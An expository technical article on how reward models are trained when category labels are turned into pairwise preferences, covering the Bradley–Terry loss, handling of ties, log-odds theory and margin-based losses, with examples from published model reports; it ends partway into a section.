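# What reward models learn when category labels are turned into preferences

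## From category labels to comparisons and a reward score

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, higher for better responses. Developers of language models use it as a stand-in for human judgement, since people cannot read every response produced in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers can also use the score without further training, by generating several responses to a prompt and keeping the top-scoring one, a method called best-of-N sampling. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls reward models proxy objectives. Training on their scores also reinforces responses that they score highly by mistake.

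The reward model learns its scores from judgements, usually made by people. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. The contractors also rated each response's overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. Chat products collect cruder judgements when users click thumbs up or thumbs down.

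A category label places one response in one of a few ordered classes, such as bad, acceptable and good, or one to five stars. Developers could train a model to predict these labels directly, but more often they turn them into pairs, with one response marked as preferred and the other as rejected. Lambert describes this as the most common practice even when annotators have supplied scores.

Researchers turn labels into pairs partly for convenience. Pairs are simple and fit standard models of choice, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. The usual training loss needs no absolute labels, and existing software is built for pairs. Pairing can also remove differences in how harshly people rate. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to rate AI-written hypotheses from 1 to 9, then built pairs only from ratings by the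 same scientist, so a harsh rater's 4 was never compared with a lenient rater's 7.

Another common argument for pairs, that comparing two things is easier than scoring one, does not apply here because the annotators have already done the scoring. Converting their labels into pairs does not add any human comparisons.

### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

Nearly all of this training rests on a model from the statistics of tournaments. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, recount. Each competitor has a strength, and the probability that one beats another depends only on the difference. For two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to a prompt $x$, with rewards $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$:

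$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Call the difference inside the brackets the reward gap. A gap of 0 gives each response a 50% chance of winning, a gap of 1 gives the first response 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. (The gap is the log-odds of winning, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$.)

Training runs this backwards. Given a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, the developer adjusts the network to make the recorded outcome probable, which means minimising

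$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

averaged over all the pairs. The loss is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, 0.13 when the preferred response leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the whole exercise as logistic regression on reward differences, which is accurate and makes it sound less mysterious.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. DPO uses the same loss but replaces the reward with a constant $\beta$ times the logarithm of a ratio, the response's probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under a fixed reference model.

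Two features of the loss matter for category labels. The first is that it has no outcome for a tie. The probabilities of "$y_1$ wins" and "$y_2$ wins" add up to one, and one response in each pair has to be $y^+$. Even if tied pairs are left out of the training data, the trained network still scores them, because the reward is a function of the text. It assigns a number to every response and therefore a gap to every pair, including pairs it never saw. In work on video generation, *Reward Lightning* (2026) reports that the Bradley–Terry loss often leaves tied pairs with sizeable gaps, as if one video had clearly won.

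The other feature is that the data fix only the gaps between responses to the same prompt. Take any reward function and add to it some quantity $f(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone. The gap becomes

$$\big(r(x,y_1) + f(x)\big) - \big(r(x,y_2) + f(x)\big) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

and every predicted probability stays where it was. Rafailov and colleagues treat two such reward functions as equivalent, and show that they also lead to the same optimal language model under the standard RLHF objective. The InstructGPT team used up some of this freedom by shifting the rewards until the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero.

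Converting category labels into comparisons within each prompt loses information about how responses to different prompts compare. Suppose all five responses to one prompt are labelled good and all five responses to another are labelled bad. Neither prompt yields a usable pair, so nothing in the converted data shows that the first prompt's responses were better. This does no harm when the score is only used to choose among responses to one prompt, but it matters a great deal if someone later wants to block every response that scores below a fixed cut-off. Comparing responses across prompts would restore this information, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) finds no inherent advantage in the customary restriction to a single prompt.

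### Converting five labels by hand

Suppose an annotator labels five responses to one prompt, marking A, B and C as good and D and E as bad. The developer lists every unordered pair of responses and compares their labels. If the labels differ, the pair is strict and the response with the higher label is preferred, and if they match, the pair is a within-class tie.

| | B (good) | C (good) | D (bad) | E (bad) |
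|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (good) | tie | tie | A wins | A wins |
| B (good) | | tie | B wins | B wins |
| C (good) | | | C wins | C wins |
| D (bad) | | | | tie |

That makes ten pairs, six strict and four tied. In general, $g$ good responses and $b$ bad ones give $g \times b$ strict pairs, and the rest are ties. A prompt with four good responses and one bad one gives four strict pairs and six ties, while one with five good responses gives ten ties and no strict pairs.

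Ties are this common in real projects too. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, had an AI judge label 2,400 answers to legal questions, four for each of 600 combinations of question and retrieved documents. The labels recorded whether the answer attempted the question or abstained, whether the documents supported it, and whether it was correct and complete. A fixed rule compared two answers on these labels in order, and the first difference decided the winner. Comparing every pair within each set of four gave 3,600 comparisons, of which 1,220 produced a winner. The team discarded the other 2,380, about two thirds, as ties. A scale with more steps may not prevent ties, because judges may use only a few of the steps. In *IdeaReward* (2026), a study of reward models for research ideas, AI judges restricted to whole-number ratings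 often produced exact ties in more than 40–60% of cases.

Some developers also use only some of the strict pairs. Lambert describes one recipe that pairs the highest-rated response with a random lower-rated one, which would leave a single pair from the table above. Bao and colleagues had five rated hypotheses per scientist and kept only the consecutive pairs (first with second, second with third, and so on), because the other pairs follow by transitivity. When they included those inferable pairs, accuracy reached nearly 90% on the training data but stayed below 60% on the test data. The InstructGPT team saw the same overfitting and fixed it while keeping all the pairs, by processing every comparison from one prompt together in a single training step.

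Thinning of this kind works poorly with coarse labels. If A, B and C share one label, and D and E share a lower one, then three of the four consecutive pairs (A–B, B–C and D–E) are ties. If the developer then drops the ties, only C–D remains. The data no longer imply that A beats D, because that inference relied on A and B being tied with C. Bao and colleagues also dropped ties, but on a nine-point scale, where fewer consecutive pairs should be lost.

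### Three kinds of data that look alike

Within-class ties come from labels on single responses, so the annotator who called A good may never have seen B. Matching labels show only that both responses belong to the same class, and responses in a class can differ widely in quality.

A tie that a judge declares after seeing both responses is a different kind of evidence, because the judge compared them and found no difference worth reporting. Arena, a public website where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots, has a "tie" button for this. In *TrustRoboReward* (2026), which concerns reward models for robots, an AI judge watches two videos of a robot attempting the same task and may declare a tie only when the videos "genuinely show the same level of task completion". This rule is narrow to keep ties from making up too much of the data.

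Annotators can also grade a pair, for example by marking "A is slightly better". Lambert gives a five-point example that runs from A much better to B much better, with a tie in the middle. An eight-point version has no midpoint, so it doesn't allow ties. Lambert points out that a grade on a pair and a rating of a single response are both stored in the dataset as a single integer. A 3 can mean "this response is okay" or "these two responses are equally good", and readers can only tell which from the documentation.

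Bao and colleagues' tests of AI judges show how much the first two kinds can differ. When the judges rated hypotheses one at a time, they often gave near-identical scores to pairs that scientists had rated differently. When asked which of the two was better, they agreed with the scientists in 53–61% of pairs. So the near-identical scores did not reflect a considered judgment that the hypotheses were equally good. The direct comparisons were also unreliable, since they changed when the researchers swapped the order of the hypotheses or rephrased the question.

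### What the annotator meant, and two ways to miss it

The intended ordering is the one the annotator meant to convey. It ranks every response in a higher category above every response in a lower one, and treats responses in the same category as either equal or unordered. An annotator who gives two answers the same "safe" label may mean that they are equally safe, or may have had no view about which is safer, and the label doesn't distinguish the two.

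A reward model can miss the intended ordering by getting the order wrong, for instance by scoring D above C. It can also get the order right and the spacing wrong. Here are two invented reward models for the five responses above:

| | A (good) | B (good) | C (good) | D (bad) | E (bad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | −2.0 | −2.1 |
| Model 2 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | −2.1 |

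Both models order all six strict pairs correctly, so both have 100% pairwise accuracy. But Model 2 puts a gap of 7 between two good responses and a gap of 0.1 between a good response and a bad one.

The size of the gap matters in RLHF, although Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, since any transformation that preserves the order leaves the best response on top. Their argument holds for best-of-N sampling, where both models pick A. Under the standard RLHF objective, however, the optimal language model multiplies the original odds of one response against another by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With $\beta = 1$, using Model 2 multiplies the odds of A against B by about 1,100, even though the annotator did not distinguish between them, and the odds of C against D,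 which the annotator did distinguish, by about 1.1. The experiments in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) are consistent with this. The variance of the rewards strongly correlated with how much reward rose during training, while ranking accuracy on its own sometimes did not.

How serious the gap between the reward scores of A and B is depends on what the annotator meant by putting them in the same category. If the annotator meant that they are equally good, any gap is an error, though a gap of 0.1 is too small to matter much. If the annotator meant to leave them unordered, no ranking of A and B contradicts the labels, but a gap of 7 still steers training toward a preference the annotator never reported.

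### What developers do with the ties

The simplest option is to drop the ties and train only on the strict pairs, as Franzone and colleagues did. A developer can instead replace Bradley–Terry with a model that gives ties their own probability. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this for DPO with two such models, Rao–Kupper and Davidson. A third option is to train on each tie as if each response won half the time, and *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) gives this loss for pairs labelled as ties. The developer can also skip the conversion to preferences and train on the category labels directly, much as some reward models for mathematics learn from individual solutions labelled "correct" or "incorrect".

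Another reason for splitting is to make the model rely less on spurious features, which are properties such as length that correlate with better labels in training but don't make a response better. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) add pairs of equal value to the training data for this purpose in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*.

However ties are handled, a developer with three or more categories also has to decide how to weight the strict pairs. The developer could, for example, make good over bad count for more than good over acceptable by requiring a larger reward gap when the labels are further apart.

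## Dropping the ties: what two categories teach the model

When annotators use only two labels, good and bad, ties can make up most of the comparisons. Dropping them loses none of the orderings the annotators expressed, because an annotator who gives two responses the same label has not ranked them. Any training target the developer assigns to such a tie is a guess. Under one assumption, the remaining strict pairs are also enough to recover an exact quantity for each response, however many ties the developer drops.

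### The log-odds result

The assumption concerns how labels vary. If many annotators judge the same response, some may mark it good and others bad. Let $p_i$ be the probability that response $i$ gets the label good, and suppose that the labels of two responses to the same prompt are independent. A pair can then turn out in four ways:

| Label of $i$ | Label of $j$ | Probability | What the developer does |
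|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | $p_i\,p_j$ | drops the pair |
| good | bad | $p_i(1-p_j)$ | records a win for $i$ |
| bad | good | $(1-p_i)\,p_j$ | records a win for $j$ |
| bad | bad | $(1-p_i)(1-p_j)$ | drops the pair |

Among the pairs that remain, the odds that $i$ is the good one are

$$\frac{p_i(1-p_j)}{(1-p_i)\,p_j} = \frac{p_i/(1-p_i)}{p_j/(1-p_j)}$$

Taking logarithms turns this ratio into a difference. Write $\text{logit}\,p$ for the log-odds $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and the result is

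$$P(i \text{ is the good one} \mid \text{labels differ}) = \sigma(\text{logit}\,p_i - \text{logit}\,p_j)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with $\text{logit}\,p$ in place of the reward. The Bradley–Terry loss for a pair is lowest when the predicted chance of winning equals the actual chance, and here one reward function achieves that for every pair. So with enough data and a flexible enough network, dropping the ties does not bias the reward gap, and training gives $r(x,y_i) = \text{logit}\,p_i + f(x)$, where $f(x)$ is a per-prompt constant that comparisons don't determine.

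Suppose annotators mark one response good 90% of the time and another 50% of the time. The two responses' labels differ in half of all pairings, and in those the first response wins nine times as often as the second, so the reward gap is $\log 9 = 2.20$. If the rates are instead 99% and 90%, about 89% of pairings are ties. In the other 11%, the first response wins eleven times as often as the second (0.099 against 0.009), so the gap is $\log 11 = 2.40$. The reward gap is larger in the second example, although the rates differ by only 9 percentage points rather than 40.

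The discarded ties carried some information. A response with a probability of 0.5 also beats one with a probability of 1/12 by eleven to one, which gives the same gap of 2.40 for a much worse pair. The two pairs differ in how often they tie and in which class. This information mostly shows how good the responses are overall, which a developer doesn't need if they only want to choose among responses to one prompt.

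*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves a more general version that starts from the finished pairs. If the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt are drawn independently from two distributions, $p_+$ and $p_-$, then Bradley–Terry training recovers $\log(p_+/p_-)$, again up to a constant. When responses are labelled independently, $p_+$ is proportional to the probability that the language model writes a response times the probability that the response is labelled good, and $p_-$ is proportional to the same writing probability times the probability that the response is labelled bad. The writing probability cancels in the ratio, leaving the log-odds of a good label, so a response gets no extra reward just for being common.

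### When labels are not independent

Annotators often label all the responses to a prompt in one sitting, which can make the labels correlated. Take the responses with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 again, but suppose that any annotator strict enough to reject the first also rejects the second. Then both are labeled good 50% of the time, only the first is labeled good 40% of the time, and neither is labeled good 10% of the time. The first response wins every pair that isn't a tie, so the reward gap, which should be 2.20, has no upper limit.

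Dembczyński, Kotłowski and Hüllermeier (2012), in *Consistent Multilabel Ranking through Univariate Loss Minimization*, study a problem with the same structure, in which each of several items attached to an input is either relevant or not. They point out that the chance of "$i$ good, $j$ bad" minus the chance of "$j$ good, $i$ bad" equals $p_i - p_j$, however the two labels depend on each other. So in any single pair, the response that wins more often is still the one with the better chance of a good label. With many items, though, the gaps that suit the separate pairs may not fit together into one set of scores, and earlier work had shown that the pairwise logistic loss can then produce a wrong ranking even with unlimited data. Dembczyński and colleagues prove that ordinary logistic loss, applied to each item separately, still ranks correctly.

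Some dependence is harmless because it cancels within each strict pair, as when a harsh annotator lowers the log-odds of every response to a prompt by the same amount. Statisticians rely on this cancellation in conditional logistic regression, where groups with identical outcomes drop out of the calculation for the same reason.

A different problem arises when someone produces the preferred response by editing the rejected one. Pukdee and colleagues note that the Bradley–Terry model may not fit such data, because the two texts are closely related. They show that when no Bradley–Terry model fits, training finds the one closest to the true preference probabilities, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points when no Bradley–Terry model fit the data, and 2.8 points when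 one did.

### The chance of a good label is not the degree of quality

The resulting reward measures how likely annotators are to call a response good, which can differ a lot from how good they think it is. Suppose 99% of annotators accept a plain, correct summary, and 90% accept a much more insightful one whose tone puts off the rest. The plain summary's reward is higher by 2.40, even if everyone who accepts both prefers the insightful one. Two answers that 99% of annotators accept get equal rewards, even if one barely passes and the other is superb.

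Whether this is a defect depends on the labels. For "safe" and "unsafe", it is close to what a developer wants, because a response that one annotator in ten considers unsafe is riskier than one that hardly anyone considers unsafe. For "helpful" and "unhelpful", it rewards inoffensive answers.

Two responses with the same label also usually get different rewards, and the difference reflects how likely each was to be marked good. If both were marked good but one was more likely to be, the strict pairs support ranking that one higher, though an annotator who meant that the two were equal would disagree.

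In practice hardly anyone labels the same response a hundred times, so the network has to estimate $p_i$ from similar responses. The reward therefore reflects the share of good labels among responses with the same recognisable features. Sometimes developers can measure the probability directly. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) estimates the value of a partial solution by having a language model complete it many times and counting how often the completions reach the right answer. To build a training target for a pair of partial solutions, the method treats their success rates $p$ and $q$ as the probabilities of two independent yes-or-no outcomes, as in the table above.

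### Bipartite ranking

Machine-learning researchers studied this problem, which they call bipartite ranking, well before language models had reward models. The task is to learn a score that puts items labelled positive above items labelled negative. The standard measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly drawn positive item scores higher than a randomly drawn negative one, with equal scores counting as half. This is the same as pairwise accuracy over all the strict pairs.

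Agarwal (2018), in *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses*, links labels to pairs through a sampling procedure that draws two labelled items, starts again if the labels match, and otherwise records which one was positive. This is the developer's rule for dropping ties, and Agarwal's formula for the probability that the first item is the positive one is the conditional probability derived above.

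Ranking items by their probability of a positive label gives the best possible AUC, as does ranking them by any score that increases with that probability. Lukasik, Menon and colleagues (2025), in *Bipartite Ranking From Multiple Labels*, note that this holds whatever the balance of the classes, so the ideal ranking is the same whether 5% or 95% of responses are good. Items with exactly equal probabilities can go in either order without lowering the AUC. With three or more classes (multipartite ranking), there is often no such simple answer.

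Developers cannot easily optimise AUC directly, because it changes in jumps as scores cross, so they minimise a smoother loss and hope that AUC improves too. In *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization*, Gao and Zhou (2012) proved that minimising the pairwise logistic loss, which is the Bradley–Terry loss, leads to the best possible AUC as the data grow without limit. They also proved that the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-\text{gap})$, lacks this guarantee, using three items with increasing probabilities of a positive label. The hinge loss for each pair is lowest at a gap of exactly 1, but if the first and second items are 1 apart and the second and third are 1 apart, the first and third must be 2 apart. The logistic loss avoids this conflict because its best gap for each pair is the difference in log-odds, and these differences add up across the three items.

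These guarantees require independent labels, and they do not show that pairs are necessary. A developer could instead use ordinary logistic regression to train a network to predict each response's label separately. The ideal output is again $\text{logit}\,p$, but without an unknown constant. Agarwal proves that a small excess in this loss implies a small shortfall in ranking, and *Bipartite Ranking* (Menon and Williamson, 2016) shows that several ranking and probability-estimation risks have equivalent minimisers. With two categories and unlimited data, converting to pairs and dropping the ties therefore gives the same ranking as a classifier.

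With limited data, different losses can give slightly different results. *AceMath* (2024), Nvidia's report on its mathematics models, compares reward models trained with several losses on the same correct and incorrect solutions. Each model had to pick the best of eight solutions to each problem. At 7 billion parameters, the Bradley–Terry model averaged 67.4% when the team computed the loss over all the strict pairs for a problem together, and about the same when it processed each pair separately. A classifier and a regression model both averaged just under 67%. At 72 billion parameters, Bradley–Terry led the classifier by 69.5% to 68.7%. These differences are small, and the team had assembled the data with the Bradley–Terry loss in mind.

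### When the labels never vary

The log-odds result holds only when the probabilities are strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose every annotator would mark responses $a$ and $b$ good and responses $c$ and $d$ bad. The log-odds are then infinite, so no finite gap minimizes the loss. The loss on a pair is 0.0067 at a gap of 5 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10, and it keeps falling as the gap grows. Training pushes the classes apart for as long as it runs, so the final gap depends on when the developer stops and on any penalty for large weights.

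The order inside each class is a separate problem. Here are three sets of scores for the four responses, with the gaps for the strict pairs $a$–$c$, $a$–$d$, $b$–$c$ and $b$–$d$:

| $a$ (good) | $b$ (good) | $c$ (bad) | $d$ (bad) | Gaps | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | −2 | −4 | 7, 9, 5, 7 | 0.0022 |
| 3 | 5 | −4 | −2 | 7, 5, 9, 7 | 0.0022 |
| 4 | 4 | −3 | −3 | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 0.0009 |

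The first two rows have opposite orders within both classes but exactly the same loss, because they contain the same four gaps in a different order. Nothing in the strict pairs favours $a$ over $b$ or $b$ over $a$.

The third row does slightly better than either. The loss curve is convex, so narrowing a gap from 7 to 5 raises the loss more than widening another from 7 to 9 lowers it. For a fixed average gap, equal scores within each class therefore give the lowest loss. So dropping the ties still creates some pressure towards equality, even though no training pair compares two items from the same class.

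That pressure is weak. Multiplying the scores in the first row by 1.2 gives 6, 3.6, −2.4 and −4.8, and lowers the average loss to 0.0007, below that of the equal scores. A network can therefore reduce its loss as easily by scaling up uneven scores as by evening them out.

If a network could set every score separately, started them all at zero and trained on all four pairs equally, $a$ and $b$ would keep equal scores. Real networks compute scores from features that many responses share, so raising the score of $a$ also raises the scores of similar responses. If $a$ has more in common with the good responses to other prompts than $b$ does, it will score higher. The shared feature may be real quality or something spurious. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) gives the example of Bradley–Terry models using the level of detail in a mathematical solution as a stand-in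 for correctness.

Uneven pairing also separates responses with the same label. Suppose the developer keeps $a$–$c$, $a$–$d$ and $b$–$c$ but leaves out $b$–$d$. With all scores at zero, each comparison pushes its winner up by the same amount, so the first training step moves $a$ twice as far as $b$. This gap comes from the developer's choice of pairs, not from the annotators. Developers can avoid it by using every strict pair for a prompt, or by ensuring that responses with the same label appear equally often.

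### Mathematics reward models

Mathematics is the clearest example of labels that never vary, since a program can check a final answer. *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) describes a reward model from Alibaba trained on 618,000 problems in English and Chinese, with six solutions to each. The team labelled a solution positive if its final answer was correct and negative otherwise. They removed problems whose six solutions were all correct or all incorrect, and trained on the strict pairs from the rest. They also added solutions from models of different sizes and stages of training so that the remaining data would not be too easy.

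A given solution is either correct or incorrect, but the network cannot always determine which from the text. For example, a line of reasoning may lead to the right answer nine times out of ten. The log-odds result then applies again, with $p$ as the chance that a solution with these features is correct.

The Qwen team went on to use the order inside each class. In reinforcement learning they combined the reward model's score $r_m$ with a correctness check $r_v$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one:

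$$r = \sigma(0.5\,r_m) + (r_v - 1)$$

A correct solution always gets a reward between 0 and 1 and an incorrect one between −1 and 0, so no reward-model error can put a wrong answer above a right one. Among correct solutions, one that the reward model scores at 2 gets 0.73 and one it scores at −2 gets 0.27. The report presents the reward model as a source of finer feedback on the quality of reasoning. But none of its training pairs compared two correct solutions, so within that group it can only estimate which solution looked more likely to be correct. That estimate may correlate with sound reasoning, but it may also correlate with a familiar style.

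*AceMath* describes a similar design with 356,000 problems and an extra step. Automatic checkers sometimes mark a correct answer wrong because of its format, so the team scored the candidates with Alibaba's reward model and sampled from the 14 highest-scoring correct solutions and the 14 lowest-scoring incorrect ones. This raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average from 67.1% to 67.4%. By the formula of Pukdee and colleagues, it should also have changed what the model learned. Features that Alibaba's model scored highly became more common among the preferred solutions and rarer among the rejected ones, so the new reward model would rank correct solutions partly as Alibaba's model does.

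### Llama 3 and the removal of close calls

Meta went further and discarded some pairs that had a winner. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that annotators compared two responses and graded the chosen one as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. Meta trained its reward model, and later the language model through DPO, only on pairs with the top two grades. Annotators had compared the responses in the discarded pairs, so this filter loses more information than removing within-class ties does.

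One argument for such a filter is that annotators are most likely to mislabel close calls. In the theory of Pukdee and colleagues, widely separated rewards are also easier to learn, because a moderate error in a score does not reverse the order. But they find that wide separation is not enough if the comparisons poorly cover the cases the model will have to judge. They trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested each model on the same set of general instructions. Two datasets that emphasise safety gave wide margins but accuracies of only 74–75%. A third, SHP, had narrower margins but better coverage, and reached 78%. By analogy, a developer who keeps only clear wins could end up with a model trained on few comparisons between two decent answers, which are often the comparisons it has to make in use.

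Meta's annotators also edited some chosen responses to improve them, which gave rankings of edited over chosen over rejected. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley–Terry model may be wrong for data like these pairs of edited and original responses.

### A legal reward model built from strict pairs

Franzone and colleagues kept 1,220 of the 3,600 comparisons in their legal project. The project shows that strict pairs can work well but can also mislead. The team gave language models 100 expert-written questions on criminal law in Victoria, Australia, each with ten retrieved passages that sometimes included the one supporting the answer.

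The team's rule compared two answers on one label after another, but it applied in full only when the passages could support an answer. In that case, an attempt beat an abstention. When the passages could not support an answer, an abstention beat any attempt and nothing else counted. This explains most of the ties, since 1,453 of the 2,380 discarded comparisons came from questions that the passages could not answer. The language models abstained on about 81% of those questions, so most of these ties were between two short refusals, and dropping them lost little. But two unsupported answers also tied, even if one was a cautious near miss and the other a confident invention.

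The strict pairs were reliable. When the team rebuilt them using labels from other AI judges, 91.7% kept the same winner and only 1.2% reversed. The judges agreed almost perfectly on whether a response had attempted an answer, and that distinction alone decided 957 of the 1,220 pairs. Faithfulness to the passages decided 169, correctness 56 and completeness 38.

So most of the training data had labels that hardly vary, and any feature that separates the classes can then dominate what the model learns. Here that feature was length. In pairs of an attempt and an abstention, attempts averaged 94 tokens (word fragments) when they won and 104 when they lost, while abstentions averaged 12 when they won and 11 when they lost. The few pairs of two attempts were about equal in length.

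The team used the pairs to train language models with DPO, then scored responses by the probability the models gave them. Ministral-8B chose the right response in 59.3% of the legal test pairs before training and 61.9% after training on the legal pairs. Training instead on a general dataset about using retrieved documents raised accuracy to 67.6%, but adding the legal pairs to that dataset lowered it to 66.0%. The team then rewrote the refusals and rejected answers to match the preferred ones in length and structure while keeping their faults. Accuracy rose to 81.8% with the rewritten legal pairs alone and to 84.9% with both datasets.

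The test pairs had been rewritten in the same kind of way, so part of that jump probably comes from a closer match between training and test. Results on American law are a more independent check. On 500 yes-or-no questions about housing statutes, Ministral-8B improved from 54.2% to 70.4% after training on both datasets. Before training it had chosen "yes" almost every time. On 117 bar exam questions it improved only from 56.4% to 60.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few questions.

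## Weighting the comparisons when there are three or more categories

With two categories, every strict pair compares a good response with a bad one. If annotators instead sort responses into bad, acceptable and good, the responses in a pair can differ by one category, as in good over acceptable, or by two, as in good over bad. The plain Bradley–Terry loss treats both kinds of pair the same.

One argument for weighting comparisons differently is that a wide difference in category is more reliable evidence that one response is better. Annotators who hesitate between neighbouring categories will sometimes place the better of two responses one category too low, but an error of two categories should be rare.

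Another argument is that a developer may mind much more when a reward model ranks a bad response above a good one than when it ranks an acceptable one above a good one. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) gives the example of a system choosing between an action that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic and one that is always mediocre. The choice depends on how far apart the three outcomes are in value, as well as on their order.

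### Losses built for graded comparisons

Most losses that use the size of a preference come from projects where annotators graded pairs of responses. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews three of these losses and proposes a fourth. In the formulas below, $\Delta$ is the reward of the preferred response minus the reward of the rejected one.

Meta's report on its second generation of language models, *Llama 2* (2023), subtracts a margin from the gap:

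$$-\log \sigma(\Delta - m)$$

The margin $m$ grows with the grade. In one of Meta's settings, it was 3 for "significantly better", then 2, 1, and 0 for "negligibly better". Larger margins widen the gaps between rewards. If one response beats another 90% of the time, the plain loss is lowest at a reward gap of 2.20. With the same margin on every comparison, the best gap is 3.10 for a margin of 1 and 5.08 for a margin of 3.

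Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, put the grade outside the logarithm:

$$-m \log \sigma(\Delta)$$

Here $m$ is 1, 2 or 3, so a "much better" pair counts as if it appeared in the training data three times. If every comparison of two responses gets the same grade, the weight doesn't change the best gap between them, but it gives the pair more influence on a network that has to compromise between many pairs.

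Soft labels, which Afsharrad and colleagues credit to Gunter and colleagues (2024), turn the grade into a probability $p$ that the preferred response is better:

$$-p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p) \log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

With $p$ set to 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for the four grades, the loss is lowest at gaps of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. So this version gives each grade a target gap, and the loss rises if the actual gap exceeds it.

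The developer has to pick all of these numbers by hand. Afsharrad and colleagues learn them instead. They apply the ordered logit model to the reward gap, so that thresholds cut the gap into grades. If $\Delta$ is now the reward of $y_1$ minus the reward of $y_2$, the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ by grade $k$ or more is

$$P(\text{grade} \ge k) = \sigma(\Delta - \zeta_k)$$

and the probability of exactly grade $k$ is the difference between two neighbouring values. Suppose the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, with mirror images for preferences in the other direction. A gap of 2 then gives "much better" a probability of 27%, "better" 35% and "slightly better" 20%, which leaves 18% for no preference or a preference for the other response.

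The threshold model also helps to explain the subtracted margin, because its formula for "grade $k$ or more" has the same form as Meta's, with the threshold in place of $m$. Meta's loss therefore rewards a gap for being large enough to justify the grade but, unlike the threshold model, never penalises it for being too large.

### How well they work

Wang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 6,766 pairs with each loss and tested the results on RewardBench, a public set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The models trained with the plain and margin losses both scored 91.5, and the one trained with the scaled loss scored 92.7. Starting from a model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings raised the scores to 92.7 for the plain loss, 93.0 for the margin loss and 93.7 for the scaled loss. When they used the same three losses in DPO, the resulting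 chat models were nearly indistinguishable.

Meta found that its margin improved accuracy mainly on pairs that were easy to separate, and that large margins pushed the reward scores towards two clusters. It later removed the margin, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the reason as "diminishing improvements after data scaling". One plausible explanation is that a large dataset already shows how strong a preference is through how often one kind of response beats another.

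Afsharrad and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each of two datasets with seven-level grades, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and tested them on RewardBench and a second benchmark, RM-Bench. Averaging their reported scores over the six combinations gives:

| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracted margin | 75.4 | 62.8 |
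| Scaled loss | 76.8 | 62.0 |
| Soft labels | 73.8 | 59.9 |
| Learned thresholds, symmetric | 78.5 | 63.8 |
| Learned thresholds, asymmetric | 75.1 | 60.1 |

The symmetric version requires "much better" and "much worse" to have mirror-image thresholds. It had the best score in 7 of the 12 comparisons, but its average lead over the best hand-set loss was only one or two points. The asymmetric version, which learns each threshold separately, did worse than both the margin loss and the scaled loss. So learning the thresholds helped only when they were constrained to be symmetric.

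The symmetric version looks stronger on other measures. On 448 held-out pairs, it predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. Models trained with the hand-set losses, with thresholds fitted afterwards, reached at most 16.1% and 48.7%. The symmetric version's RewardBench score hardly changed when the researchers shifted training grades by one level, even when they shifted every grade, presumably because the thresholds could shift too.

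Compared with plain Bradley–Terry, the method also reduced the number of errors on RewardBench from 433 to 282 and the average gap in the wrong direction from 3.83 to 0.50. Part of the drop in the gap may only reflect a change of scale, because the researchers added a penalty on the thresholds that keeps the rewards small, and the plain loss has no such limit. Without the penalty, the model could keep lowering its loss by scaling up the rewards and thresholds together.

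### From grades on pairs to differences between labels

A developer with category labels has no grades on pairs, only the difference between two labels.

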